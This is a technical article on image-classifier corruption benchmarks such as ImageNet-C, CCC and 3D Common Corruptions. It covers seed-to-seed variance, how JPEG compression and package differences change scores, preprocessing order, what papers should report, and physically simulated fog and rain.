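Suppose one trained model classifies $N$ photographs, all with the same type of corruption at the same severity. Let $X_i$ be 1 if the model classifies image $i$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let $p_i$ be the probability of a correct answer over all possible random draws of the corruption. If the corruption is fog, for example, $p_i$ is 1 for a photograph the model always recognises, 0 for one it never recognises, and somewhere in between when the answer depends on where the thick patches fall.

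The accuracy is $A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i X_i$, and its average over all seeds is the mean of the $p_i$. A single $X_i$ has variance $p_i(1-p_i)$. Since the program makes a separate draw for each image, the variances add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}(A) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i) \;\le\; \frac{1}{4N}.$$

The standard deviation is at most $1/(2\sqrt{N})$, because $p(1-p)$ is never larger than 1/4, its value at $p = 1/2$. This limit is 0.22 percentage points for the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set and 0.5 points for a test set of 10,000.

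A new seed can change the score more when the test set is small. To save computation, *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) restricts its ImageNet-C tests to ten classes. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so ten classes give 500 images, and accuracy could vary across seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2.2 points.

The true spread should be well below the limit, because the limit assumes that the model has an even chance of getting each image right. Suppose that a model always gets the same 60% of 50,000 images right and the same 30% wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 5,000. The sum is then 5,000 × 0.25 = 1,250, and the standard deviation is 0.07 points. The usual error bar for an accuracy, $\sqrt{A(1-A)/N}$, would be 0.21 points here, which is wider because it also covers the variation from which photographs happen to be in the test set.

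A tester can estimate the spread without knowing any $p_i$ by corrupting every photograph twice with different draws. The result for image $i$ changes between right and wrong with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$, which is twice its term in the sum. If $d$ is the share of images whose result changes, the variance of the score is about $d/(2N)$. For example, if the result changes for 8% of 50,000 images, the standard deviation is about 0.09 points.

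Averaging reduces the spread further. If each severity uses new random draws, the mean accuracy over the five severities of one corruption type has a standard deviation of at most 0.10 points. For the plain mean over all 75 corrupted copies, 30 of which involve no randomness, the standard deviation is at most 0.02 points.

### One pattern for all images

A tester could instead generate a single fog texture and put it on every photograph. The results for different images would then depend on the same draw, and the variance gains a second term:

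$$\mathrm{Var}(A) = \frac{1}{N^2}\Big[\sum_i p_i(1-p_i) + \sum_{i\ne j}\mathrm{Cov}(X_i, X_j)\Big].$$

The sum of the $N(N-1)$ covariances is divided by $N^2$, which is almost the same number, so their contribution stays close to the average covariance between two images, however large the test set is.

For example, suppose that half of all fog textures are thickest in the middle, where photographers tend to put the object, and that a model scores 40% with those textures and 60% with the rest. If all images share one texture, the score is either 40% or 60%, depending on the seed. The standard deviation across seeds is 10 points, whether the test uses 500 images or 50,000. If each image has its own texture, the score over 50,000 images is close to 50% with almost any seed.

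Per-image draws don't widen the range of patterns, though. The frost function picks a photograph and a crop separately for each image, so its seed-to-seed spread stays within the limit of 0.22 points. But it uses only five photographs of frost, each on about 10,000 of the 50,000 images. Testing more images or more crops would measure more precisely how a model copes with those five photographs, but five others might give a different result. If a model's accuracy typically varied by 5 points from one frost photograph to the next, the mean over five photographs would vary by about 2.2 points from one set to another. That is ten times the limit for a change of seed, and rerunning the program with new seeds would never reveal it.

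Fog has a similar limitation, although its textures never repeat. They all come from one algorithm with one setting per severity, and that algorithm doesn't make fog banks with sharp edges. A small standard deviation over seeds therefore doesn't show how a model would score on fog of that kind.

### Comparing models and severities on the same draws

Most users of a benchmark want to know which of two models is better, and for that it helps to show both models the same corrupted images. The variance of the difference between their accuracies $A$ and $B$ is

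$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B).$$

When two models get the same random draws, a thick patch over a dog's head lowers both scores, so their covariance is positive and part of the noise cancels in the difference between them. If each model gets its own draws, the covariance is zero and the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances.

Suppose both models have the same 5,000 coin-toss images from the example above. With separate draws, they disagree on about half of these images, and the difference in accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.10 points. If they are given the same fog pattern on each image and disagree on only a fifth, the standard deviation falls to 0.06 points. Shared draws would increase it if one model tended to be right on the patterns where the other was wrong, but this is unlikely for two classifiers trained to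 recognize the same objects.

Every model evaluated on the published ImageNet-C files is tested on the same random draws. A model with fixed weights therefore gets the same score on every run, but that score still depends on which draws were saved, and rerunning the test doesn't show by how much.

If the program draws a new random pattern at each severity, a photograph's fog changes in both strength and shape between severity 2 and severity 3. A model may then fail at 2 and succeed at 3 only because a thick patch has moved off the object. This makes it hard to tell at what strength the model starts to fail on a particular photograph, but it has little effect over 50,000 images, where the random patterns add a standard deviation of at most 0.32 points to the difference between two severities.

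The remedy is to give each photograph the same random numbers at every severity. *Every Fixed Metric Has a Blind Spot* (2026), a paper on the realism of weather forecasts, does this with one of its test corruptions. It replaces some variables in a forecast, such as temperature, with those from other weather states, and keeps the choice of replacements the same across severities so that only the severity changes. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and text together, gives sample $i$ the seed $(1234 \times 1000003 + i) \bmod 2^{32}$. Every sample gets a different seed, which anyone can recompute later. The seed doesn't depend on severity, so a program that resets its generator this way before each corruption will reuse the same random numbers at every severity.

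How well this works depends on the corruption function. With the same seed, YAMLE's Gaussian noise keeps its grain and only gets stronger, and frost keeps the same photograph and crop. Fog has the same texture at severities 1 and 2, then keeps its broad shapes but gets rougher from severity 3. Snow keeps its slant, but the program enlarges the flakes by a different factor at each severity, so they land in different places. Frosted glass changes how far or how many times it swaps pixels, which changes its pattern.

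Reusing a seed also has a small drawback. All five severities then share one random draw, so averaging over them removes less of its effect on the score, and the limit for the mean rises from 0.10 points back to 0.22.

### Patterns that change over time

ImageNet-C tests a model on each photograph once per corruption type and severity, so its score doesn't measure whether the model's answer would change if the snow moved slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich made a second benchmark, ImageNet-P, to test this. It turns each validation photograph into sequences of more than 30 frames, using ten types of small change: Gaussian noise, shot noise, motion blur, zoom blur, snow, brightness, and four movements (translation, rotation, tilt and scaling). In eight of the ten, each frame is a slightly altered version of the one before. The translation sequence, for example, slides the photograph sideways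 one pixel at a time.

The score is the flip probability, the share of steps at which the model changes its first guess. A sequence of $n$ frames has $n-1$ steps. If the guess changes $k_i$ times in sequence $i$, the flip probability over $m$ sequences is

$$\mathrm{FP} = \frac{k_1 + k_2 + \dots + k_m}{m(n-1)}.$$

Frames in the two noise types don't follow from one another, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare every noisy frame with the clean first frame instead. They then divide the model's flip probability by AlexNet's, as they do with errors in ImageNet-C, and average over all ten perturbation types to get the mean flip rate.

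ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, has a flip probability of 15.6% on the scaling sequences, so its prediction changes four or five times in 30 steps while the picture only grows or shrinks a little. The mean flip rate is 58.0% for ResNet-50 and 43.2% for the larger ResNeXt-101.

The formula doesn't use the label, so a model that calls a frog a toad in every frame gets a perfect score. More stable models are therefore not always more accurate. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that VGG networks, an older design, are less accurate than ResNets on corrupted images but can be at least as stable on ImageNet-P. Batch normalization, which rescales signals inside the network, made VGG-19 more accurate on corrupted images but less stable on perturbed ones.

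Each ImageNet-P sequence has about 30 frames, but some systems need a much longer test. A model with test-time adaptation keeps adjusting its parameters to the unlabelled images it receives, so its performance depends on all the images it has already seen. The usual long test joined the fifteen ImageNet-C corruption types at severity 5 into one stream of 750,000 images. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) considered this too short in *RDumb*. The stream also switches abruptly from one corruption to the next, so the difficulty changes abruptly too.

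The Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC) benchmark applies two ImageNet-C corruptions to each image and fades one out as the other fades in. Its developers interpolated between ImageNet-C's five severities to get steps of 0.25. They then measured an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy on each combination of two corruption types and two strengths, using 5,000 photographs per combination and more than 463 million corrupted images in all. At each step, the program either weakens the first corruption or strengthens the second, whichever keeps ResNet-50's expected accuracy closer to a target. It then draws a batch of photographs, crops and mirrors them at random, and corrupts them. The corruption strength changes smoothly, but the photographs keep changing too, so the result does not resemble a video of one scene.

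CCC has three difficulties (target accuracies of 34%, 17% and 2%), three speeds (1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images per step) and three orders of corruption types, each generated from its own seed. Together these make 27 runs of 7.5 million images each.

The longer test reversed some conclusions. An adaptation method called ETA scored 43.8% on the old stream, against 18.0% for the same network without adaptation. At CCC's medium difficulty, ETA fell to 1.1%, while the network without adaptation scored 17.3%. Press and colleagues' own method, which resets the network to its original state after every 1,000 batches of 64 images, reached 38.9%. Stream length is part of the test, but it varies between studies that use the same benchmark. *RDumb++* (2026) uses the medium difficulty with streams of one million images, which might be too short to show a slow collapse.

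### What spreads have researchers measured?

No one seems to have published how much a corruption score changes when only the random draw changes. A simple experiment could measure this by keeping the same model and photographs, rerunning the fog function with ten seeds, and reporting the ten accuracies.

CCC comes closest to measuring this effect. Over nine runs at each difficulty, Press and colleagues report accuracies of 34.1 ± 0.22%, 17.3 ± 0.21% and 1.5 ± 0.02% for ResNet-50 without adaptation. But the runs also differ in how fast the corruptions change, in the order of corruption types and in the photographs drawn. With 7.5 million images per run, random patterns and random photographs together can produce a standard deviation of at most 0.02 percentage points. If the ± figures are standard deviations, nearly all of the spread at the two easier levels must come from something else,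 most likely the different mixtures of corruptions in each run.

On the old stream, the same network scored 18.0 ± 0.0% over ten runs, because the runs differed only in the order of the corruption types, which can't affect the average score of a model that doesn't adapt. For models that adapt, order matters far more than any random pattern is likely to. Tent, an early adaptation method, scored 15.6 ± 3.5% on the same stream.

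Training is also a larger source of variation. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) trained ResNet-18 with eight different seeds. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 68.2% and 68.5%, but on ImageNet-C it ranged from 34.2% to 37.6%, with a standard deviation of about 1 point. These are real differences between the networks, since the eight rank in the same order on a second corrupted test set, ImageNetV2-C, apart from one tie. Retraining a model is therefore likely to change its ImageNet-C score by much more than the 0.02 points that new corruption draws could add to the overall mean.

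## What must be fixed for two laboratories to run the same test?

A benchmark's developers can publish the corrupted images or the code that makes them. Hendrycks and Dietterich published both for ImageNet-C, which contains 75 corrupted copies of each of 50,000 photographs. These 3.75 million images would take up 564 gigabytes uncompressed at 224 by 224 pixels. The corruption functions come in a 2.1-megabyte package and can also be applied to other photographs.

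When laboratories generate the corrupted images from code, the images depend on the random numbers, the versions of the supporting libraries and the implementation. Using the same published image files removes these differences, but the JPEG compression of ImageNet-C's files changed the test.

### What JPEG compression did to ImageNet-C

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) trained one copy of the classifier Inception v3 on clean photographs and another on photographs with Gaussian noise. They drew the strength of the noise at random from between 0 and 0.4, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. They then tested both models on the released files and on images that they corrupted in memory with the published code.

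On Gaussian noise at severity 5, the noise-trained model classified 57% of the images correctly in memory and 10% from the compressed files. In one example, it correctly classified the image in memory as a space shuttle with 99% confidence, but classified the compressed version, which looks almost identical to a person, as a submarine.

The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the five severities.

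| Corruption | Clean-trained, in memory | Clean-trained, files | Noise-trained, in memory | Noise-trained, files |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian noise | 40.3 | 36.6 | 67.5 | 40.3 |
| Shot noise | 38.7 | 34.3 | 67.5 | 38.8 |
| Impulse noise | 38.0 | 34.7 | 66.4 | 37.7 |
| Defocus blur | 40.3 | 31.1 | 43.4 | 32.9 |
| Frosted glass | 26.4 | 19.3 | 39.4 | 29.8 |
| Zoom blur | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.0 | 33.1 |
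| Fog | 59.9 | 52.4 | 54.0 | 52.3 |
| Contrast | 45.2 | 35.9 | 39.0 | 35.8 |

Different random draws can't explain gaps this large, because across 50,000 images they change a score by at most a few tenths of a point.

The two versions also lead to different conclusions about noise training. The training raises accuracy on Gaussian noise by 27.2 points in memory but by only 3.7 on the files. In memory, it also lowers accuracy on fog at every severity, by 5.9 points on average. On the files, this loss almost disappears, and the noise-trained model is slightly ahead at severities 1 to 3, so a laboratory that used only the files would miss this side effect.

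The side effect also appears in CIFAR-10-C, the version of the benchmark with 32-pixel images. Ford and colleagues found that training with noise of strength up to 0.1 lowered accuracy on its fog images from 90.4% to 71.5% and on its contrast images from 92.2% to 58.9%. The network and photographs are different, but these files contain no added compression. The developers saved them as plain arrays of numbers, and all 75 copies of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images take up only 2.3 gigabytes uncompressed.

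Mixing the two versions also distorts the mean corruption error, because Hendrycks and Dietterich measured AlexNet's errors on the JPEG files. The clean-trained Inception v3 misclassifies 47.6% of the foggy JPEG files, and dividing by AlexNet's 81.9% gives a corruption error of 58%. Dividing its in-memory error of 40.1% by the same 81.9% gives 49%, so the same model appears nine points better.

Ford and colleagues report overall averages for the clean-trained model of 45.0% in memory and 38.8% on the files, but these are less useful for measuring the gap because they probably cover different corruption types. The group had trouble installing some of the supporting software and could not run motion blur, snow or frost in memory.

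### Why compression interacts with noise

JPEG compression divides an image into 8×8-pixel blocks and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It saves space by rounding the strength of each pattern, usually more roughly for the finer ones. An ordinary photograph loses little because its fine patterns are mostly weak. Gaussian noise is equally strong at every scale, so the rounding changes it much more.

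Colour noise changes even more. JPEG software usually stores colour at half the resolution in each direction, so four neighbouring pixels share one colour value. The average of four independent random values has half the standard deviation of a single value. After compression, the colour noise is therefore weaker and comes in blotches two pixels wide.

The noise-trained model had learned from noise that was independent from pixel to pixel. It probably adapted to that specific texture, and compression then removed most of its advantage. The compressed noise isn't much harder in general, since the clean-trained model lost only 3.7 points on Gaussian noise.

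Contrast reduction is affected for a different reason. At severity 5, it shrinks all brightness differences to a twentieth of their original size, so a texture that spanned 100 of the 256 brightness levels spans only five. Rounding that would be harmless in the original photograph can then erase what remains of the texture. At this severity, the clean-trained model's accuracy is 9.7% on images kept in memory and 3.4% on the files.

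Some of that loss may come from rounding rather than JPEG. Image files store brightness as whole numbers, and at this severity a full range of 256 levels shrinks to about 13. Code that corrupts images in memory can skip this rounding. For example, YAMLE's contrast function returns fractions. The `corrupt()` function of the imagecorruptions package always returns whole numbers, according to imgaug, a Python library for altering images.

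Ford and colleagues attribute the whole drop in their space-shuttle example to compression. They don't report testing this by saving their own in-memory images as JPEGs, reloading them and repeating the test. Compression is still the best explanation for the noise results, because rounding pixel values to whole levels would make little difference there.

Anyone who collects scores from several papers has to know which version of each corruption each paper used. Evaluating all the models together avoids this problem. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions, including 38 types of corruption. A comparison of that size should treat the on-disk and in-memory versions of a corruption as separate tests.

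### The same corruption in different packages

Ecosyste.ms dates the original repository's last update to August 2022. Other developers have repackaged or rewritten the functions, so readers can't tell which version a paper used if it says only "we applied ImageNet-C corruptions".

| Package | Image sizes | Motion blur | Seed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| imagenet-c 0.0.2 | 224 × 224, colour | Uses ImageMagick through Wand | No argument for it |
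| imagecorruptions 1.1.2 | Any size and shape, colour or grey | Rewritten in Python | None in the documented call |
| imgaug | At least 32 pixels each way | Calls imagecorruptions | Optional argument |
| YAMLE | Square, with separate settings for small images | Rewritten with OpenCV | No argument for it |

The requested citation for the PyPI package *imagecorruptions* is *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, a 2019 paper by Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues. Object detectors work on photographs of many shapes, so a corruption function that accepts only 224-pixel squares is of little use for them. A newer repackaging, *imagecorruptions-imaug* (version 1.1.3), includes a script that corrupts whole folders of images. The script's help text describes severities from 1 to 5, but the script accepts values only up to 4. A user can apparently get severity 5 only by omitting the severity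 option, which makes the script run all five levels.

Like YAMLE, the imagecorruptions package dropped the Wand library, which is troublesome to install and run. Tu Bui, who wrote a wrapper for imagenet-c, notes in a code comment that motion blur and snow depend on Wand, and that Wand isn't safe in a program that splits its work among copies of itself. Motion blur and snow are two of the three corruption types that Ford and colleagues could not run.

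The replacements don't necessarily produce the same blur. ImageMagick smears each point to one side. YAMLE smears it equally to both sides, so with the same settings the smear is wider and stays centred on the object. YAMLE's different starting direction makes its snow blow sideways, but it matters less when blurring photographs, because they have detail in all directions.

The frosted glass corruption goes through the image pixel by pixel and is supposed to swap each pixel with a random neighbour. The original loop was slow, so both imgaug and YAMLE rewrote it. imgaug's developers kept the random numbers in their original order, and they state that their functions give the same output as imagecorruptions.

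YAMLE's version of frosted glass handles all the pixels at once, and its images differ from those of the pixel-by-pixel loop even with the same random numbers, though the two may look alike. In the loop, a quirk of NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical arrays, turns the swap into a copy. The first half of the instruction overwrites a pixel with its neighbour's colour, and the second half then reads the overwritten pixel and writes the same colour back to the neighbour. YAMLE reads all the old colours before it writes any new ones, so colours move in both directions.

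**Severity settings.** In YAMLE, Gaussian noise at severity 5 has a strength of 0.10 for images of up to 32 pixels, 0.18 at 64 pixels and 0.38 above that. A 65-pixel image therefore gets about twice as much noise as a 64-pixel one. JPEG quality at severity 5 is 40, 25 and 7 for the same three groups.

The frosted-glass function in imgaug uses the same set of values for every image size. At severity 5, it takes colours from up to four pixels away, which is 12.5% of the width of a 32-pixel image but only 0.2% of the width of a 2,048-pixel street photograph. On the 32-pixel image, YAMLE would take colours from at most one pixel away. "Frosted glass, severity 5" can therefore describe either a ruined picture or an almost invisible change.

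**Errors.** YAMLE's fog and frost functions fail on full-size images and on some smaller ones. Frost fails at every size above 64 pixels, and between 33 and 63 pixels every corruption except the elastic transform fails. The documentation of YAMLE's wrapper specifies a square image whose size is a multiple of two, but fog fails on a 96-pixel image, which meets this requirement.

Library updates can cause errors too. For example, YAMLE's fog function refers to a number type by a name that NumPy 2.0 removed. Testers notice such errors, but a changed blur or a different severity table produces a plausible score with no warning.

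### Seeds that don't fix the images

Most of YAMLE's random corruptions draw from NumPy's shared random-number generator. If the tester doesn't seed it, every run produces different images. The average score will barely change, but nobody can regenerate the exact image that a model got wrong.

One seed at the start of the program fixes the corrupted images only if the program makes its random draws in the same order each time. If a second laboratory skips a damaged file, every later photograph gets different random values. Splitting the work between processes can be worse, because each process may start with a copy of the same generator and put the same noise on different photographs. This brings back the problem of shared patterns. A separate seed for each image, as in *VLM-RobustBench*, avoids both problems. With imgaug, the tester can pass this seed directly to the corruption function.

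YAMLE's function for impulse noise uses scikit-image, an image-processing library. Recent versions of scikit-image create a new random generator for each call, and setting NumPy's seed does not affect it. The same script can therefore produce identical Gaussian noise on every run but different impulse noise.

Laboratories that use published image files don't need to fix a random seed. They can check whether they have the same files by comparing checksums, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. TorchUncertainty, a Python library for testing how reliable models are, includes checksums for the CIFAR-10-C archive and the files inside it.

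### Corrupting before or after resizing

Classifiers usually take images of one fixed size, so the tester has to shrink and crop most photographs. The tester can apply the corruption before or after these steps, and its strength depends on the order.

Pixelation shows most clearly why both laboratories must resize and corrupt images in the same order. At severity 5, it turns the picture into blocks four pixels wide. If the tester pixelates a 448-pixel photograph and then shrinks it to 224 pixels, the blocks are only two pixels wide, the same as if the tester had shrunk it first and pixelated it at severity 2.

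Shrinking an image also weakens noise and blur. Halving its width and height by averaging each group of four pixels halves the standard deviation of Gaussian noise. At severity 5, the standard deviation drops from 0.38 to about 0.19, close to the 0.18 of severity 3. A defocus blur with a radius of ten pixels shrinks to five, which falls between severities 2 and 3.

Enlarging an image after corrupting it makes the noise coarser. One version of TorchUncertainty's tutorial corrupts 32-pixel CIFAR-10 images and then enlarges them to 256 pixels, so each noisy pixel becomes a patch eight pixels wide. If the tester enlarged the image first, the noise would vary from pixel to pixel. In a package like YAMLE, it would also be almost four times as strong at severity 5, because the program would use its settings for large images.

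Cropping an image before corrupting it, rather than after, changes the result if the corruption depends on the whole picture. Contrast reduction, for example, pulls every pixel towards the average brightness. Suppose a dark boat with a brightness of 0.2 lies under a bright sky, and the average is 0.7. At severity 5, the boat comes out at 0.675, a light grey. If the tester first crops away most of the sky and the average falls to 0.4, the boat comes out at 0.39. A bright lamp near the edge also makes the synthetic fog whiter, even if the tester later crops the lamp away.

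Another version of TorchUncertainty's tutorial shrinks and crops each photograph to 256 pixels, corrupts it, and then crops it to 224, which discards 23% of the corrupted area. With imagenet-c, the image is already 224 pixels wide before it is corrupted, so the whole corrupted area is kept.

Two laboratories can download identical ImageNet-C files and still test their models on different images if they preprocess the files differently. A common routine for clean photographs resizes them to 256 pixels and keeps the central 224. ImageNet-C's files are already 224 pixels wide, so the same routine would enlarge them by 14%, soften the noise and cut off the edges.

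### What a paper should report

A second laboratory needs at least the following:

- **The images or the code.** For published files, the paper should give the source and a checksum. For code, it should name the package and its version, along with the versions of NumPy, scikit-image, OpenCV and ImageMagick if the package uses them.
- **The random numbers.** This means the seed and the rule for applying it, for example one seed per image. Published files don't need this.
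- **The image size** at the moment of corruption, and the strength settings if the package changes them with size.
- **The order of operations**, from loading the photograph to feeding it to the model, including any rounding or JPEG compression.
- **Any training on similar corruptions.**

Laboratories that test on the official files can state most of what must be fixed in one sentence: "We used the released ImageNet-C JPEGs at 224 pixels, without resizing or cropping, and trained on no noise, blur or weather effects."

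Laboratories need to report which corruptions a model was trained on, because training on one type can also raise scores on similar types. Ford and colleagues left Gaussian noise out of their overall average because they had trained one model on it. With corruptions applied in memory, that model still led the clean-trained one by an average of 7.6 points. But this average included gains of more than 28 points each on shot noise and impulse noise, which resemble Gaussian noise. On the nine remaining types, its average lead was 3.0 points.

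The imagecorruptions developers advise against training on the fifteen main types and recommend that anyone who does so test on the four extra types instead. This helps less than it seems to, because two of the four are speckle noise and Gaussian blur, and the main types already include three other kinds of noise and four other kinds of blur. Readers can judge how new a test was for the model only if the paper lists each corruption used in training and its range of strengths.

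## What does physical simulation add, and what does it cost?

ImageNet-C's fog function does not use distance. A physical simulation takes distances and other facts about the scene as input and uses optics to compute the corruption.

### The optics of fog

The usual equation for daytime fog gives the brightness $I$ that the camera records at a pixel:

$$I = J\,t + A\,(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-b\,d}.$$

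Here $J$ is the brightness of the same pixel in clear air, and $d$ is the distance to the object it shows. The transmission $t$ is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. The attenuation coefficient $b$ is the fraction of light lost per metre over a very short path, and it is higher in thicker fog. $A$ is the brightness of the airlight where only fog is visible, so a distant enough object has brightness $A$ whatever its own colour.

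Both terms come from the same droplets. A thin slice of fog of thickness $ds$ scatters a fraction $b\,ds$ of the passing light out of its path, which leaves $e^{-bd}$ of it after $d$ metres. The slice also scatters daylight towards the camera. A slice at distance $s$ contributes $bA\,ds$, and a fraction $e^{-bs}$ of that arrives, so the total airlight is

$$\int_0^d b A\, e^{-bs}\,ds = A\,(1-e^{-bd}).$$

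Fog with $b = 0.03$ per metre removes about 3% of the remaining light with every metre, so the transmission is 0.55 at 20 metres and 0.05 at 100 metres. If $A$ is 0.9, a white wall (0.8) and a black car (0.1) next to it have brightnesses of 0.85 and 0.46 in the image at 20 metres, and the car is easy to see. At 100 metres the brightnesses are 0.895 and 0.860, a difference of nine levels out of 256.

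ImageNet-C's fog at severity 5 keeps 0.25 of every pixel's value in a normally exposed photograph. In the physical fog, transmission falls to 0.25 at $\ln 4 / 0.03$, or 46 metres, so the ImageNet-C function fogs every scene as if everything in it were 46 metres away. The physical fog would leave a face two metres from the camera with 94% of its light and a house at 150 metres with about 1%.

The equation also simplifies real fog by assuming that it is equally thick everywhere, which is not true of drifting fog banks. It assumes that the airlight is equally bright in every direction, but street lamps make it uneven at night.

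### Where the distances come from

An ordinary photograph doesn't record distance, so for Foggy Cityscapes, Sakaridis and colleagues used street scenes that two side-by-side cameras had photographed. An object's position differs slightly between the left and right pictures, and its distance is inversely proportional to this shift.

Distances measured by stereo matching are less accurate for objects farther away. Suppose an object at 100 metres shifts by 5 pixels between the two images and an object at 20 metres shifts by 25. If the matching program underestimates each shift by one pixel, it places them at 125 and 20.8 metres. The larger error does little harm in thick fog, because hardly any light arrives from that far away. With $b = 0.03$, the transmission changes from 0.05 to 0.02. In thin fog with $b = 0.005$, it changes from 0.61 to 0.54, which is more visible. For parts of the scene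 visible to only one camera, the program has to fill in a distance from the surroundings.

The full Foggy Cityscapes dataset has 20,550 images. Sakaridis and colleagues also collected 101 real photographs of foggy driving scenes and found that networks trained with the synthetic fog did significantly better on them.

The photos in most collections, including ImageNet, were each taken with a single camera, so a neural network has to estimate distances from the picture itself. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) used a network called MiDaS for this. *Test-Time Training for Robust Text-Guided Open-Vocabulary Object Counting* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the newer Depth Anything V2 to add fog to photographs in which a model must count objects.

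Such networks often estimate only relative distance, so their output shows that a car is in front of a house but not how many metres away it is. The fog equation still works, because only the product $bd$ matters, but $b$ no longer corresponds to a particular density of fog. *CrowdCC*, for example, sets $b$ to 0.18, 0.32 and 0.55 for its three strengths of haze. If those values were per metre, even the mildest haze would leave only 17% of the light from a person ten metres away, so the distances are probably on a relative scale. In that case, a tester can rank the severities but can't convert them to a visibility in metres.

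Errors at the edges of objects may matter more than errors in the overall scale. If the estimated outline of a pedestrian is a few pixels too wide, a thin strip of the distant building behind gets the same light fog as the pedestrian. This leaves a clear halo that could make the pedestrian easier for a model to detect than in real fog.

Computer-rendered scenes avoid these errors. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* found that training on both such scenes and the earlier, partly synthetic data gave better results in real fog than training on either alone.

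### Twenty corruptions from scene geometry

Kar and colleagues extended the same idea beyond weather. Their benchmark, 3D Common Corruptions, has twenty corruption types, and all but the three noise types use the geometry of the scene. Some need only a distance for each pixel, while others need a mesh, a full three-dimensional model of the surfaces.

| Group | Corruption types | Needed besides the photograph |
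| --- | --- | --- |
| Depth of field | Near focus, far focus | Distances |
| Camera motion | Blur from sideways motion, blur from forward motion | Distances |
| Video | Two kinds of H.265 compression, bit errors | Distances |
| Weather | Fog | Distances |
| Lighting | Flash, shadow, several light sources | Mesh |
| View | Field of view, roll, pitch, jitter | Mesh |
| Objects | Occlusion, scale | Mesh with labelled objects |
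| Noise | Low light, ISO noise, colour quantization | Nothing |

To simulate camera motion, the program turns the photograph into a cloud of coloured points in space, moves a virtual camera through it, and renders a view at each position. Another network fills in the gaps that open up behind objects, and the program combines the views. Near objects smear more than distant ones, whereas ImageNet-C's motion blur smears everything equally. To simulate depth of field, the program cuts the scene into layers by distance, blurs each layer according to its distance from the plane of focus, and recombines the layers.

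Kar and colleagues adjusted the strength of each corruption that has a counterpart in ImageNet-C until both had the same average SSIM, a measure of how much of an image's structure survives, at each of the five severities. The strength of the physical fog at severity 3, for example, therefore comes from ImageNet-C's fog, not from measurements of real fog.

The main test set consists of 16,000 photographs from the Taskonomy dataset. Applying fourteen corruption types at five severities produces about 1.1 million images. Taskonomy shows the insides of buildings, so the fog, though optically correct, mostly appears in places where real fog is unlikely, such as living rooms and offices.

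The models in the main experiments estimate either distances or surface normals, the direction each visible surface faces. Kar and colleagues checked two things about the corruptions.

A surface-normal model's errors on 200 of the refocused images had a correlation of 0.80 with its errors on versions made in Adobe After Effects, a commercial visual effects program. ImageNet-C's defocus blur matched the After Effects images much less closely. This supports the realism of the depth-of-field effects, but the comparison did not test the fog, and the After Effects images are themselves synthetic.

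They also made two versions of 1,280 corrupted images, one with exact distances and one with MiDaS estimates. The model's errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.79 overall, 0.90 for near focus, 0.78 for fog and 0.69 for far focus. For fog, the estimated distances therefore reproduce about 60% of the variation in error between images (0.78 squared). An average over thousands of images could be more reliable, but it could also be consistently too high or too low, which a correlation doesn't measure.

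The training experiments give some idea of what the geometry adds. Kar and colleagues further trained a surface-normal model, first with ImageNet-C's corruptions and then with three-dimensional ones as well. The table shows errors, so lower is better.

| Test | No corruption training | With ImageNet-C's corruptions | With both kinds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-C's corruptions | 6.43 | 5.78 | 5.32 |
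| 3D Common Corruptions | 6.13 | 5.94 | 5.42 |
| After Effects images | 7.84 | 6.50 | 4.94 |
| Ordinary photographs (angle, degrees) | 24.42 | 23.67 | 24.65 |

Training on ImageNet-C's corruptions cut the error on those corruptions by 10%, but the error on the three-dimensional ones by only 3%. A model can evidently learn to handle ImageNet-C's corruptions without learning much about the three-dimensional ones. The comparison favors ImageNet-C, though, because the model had trained on exactly the corruption types in that test. Training on the three-dimensional corruptions reduced error on all three corrupted sets and slightly increased it on ordinary photographs, where Kar and colleagues warn that the error measure can be noisy.

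The evidence that the two benchmarks test different things is otherwise modest. A model's errors across images have an average correlation of 0.32 between two ImageNet-C corruption types, 0.28 between two of the three-dimensional types, and 0.30 between one of each. The new corruptions are about as different from the old ones as the old ones are from each other. When Kar and colleagues applied their corruptions to ImageNet, classifiers followed broadly the same trends as on ImageNet-C, with a few exceptions. For example, the training method ANT beat another method, AugMix, on ImageNet-C, but the two performed about equally on the new version.

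### Rain and snow as particles

Fog droplets are so small and numerous that a single smooth equation can describe their combined effect. Raindrops are large enough to leave separate streaks, so a physical simulation has to place drops in front of the camera, model their fall while the shutter is open, and calculate where each streak appears in the image. Close drops leave long, broad streaks, and distant ones merge into a haze.

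*Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (2020), by Tremblay and colleagues, describes such a renderer. Existing driving datasets usually recorded only whether it was raining, so nobody could use them to measure how performance falls as the rain gets heavier. The renderer adds increasing amounts of rain to the same clear photographs from the driving datasets KITTI and Cityscapes. A second version, which Tremblay and colleagues applied to a third dataset, nuScenes, passes each photograph through a generative network before adding the physically simulated rain. In this version, another network can supply the distances.

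According to *A-BDD* (2024), a dataset of driving photographs with added weather, this renderer combines a particle simulator with a database of raindrop appearances and projects every streak onto the image individually, which takes a lot of computation. The paper also notes that the renderer leaves out the overcast sky, wet surfaces, puddles and drops on the lens.

Snow has been simulated in a similar way. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* cites a 2019 paper by von Bernuth, Volk and Bringmann on simulating photo-realistic snow and fog on existing images, and uses the same fog equation as that line of work.

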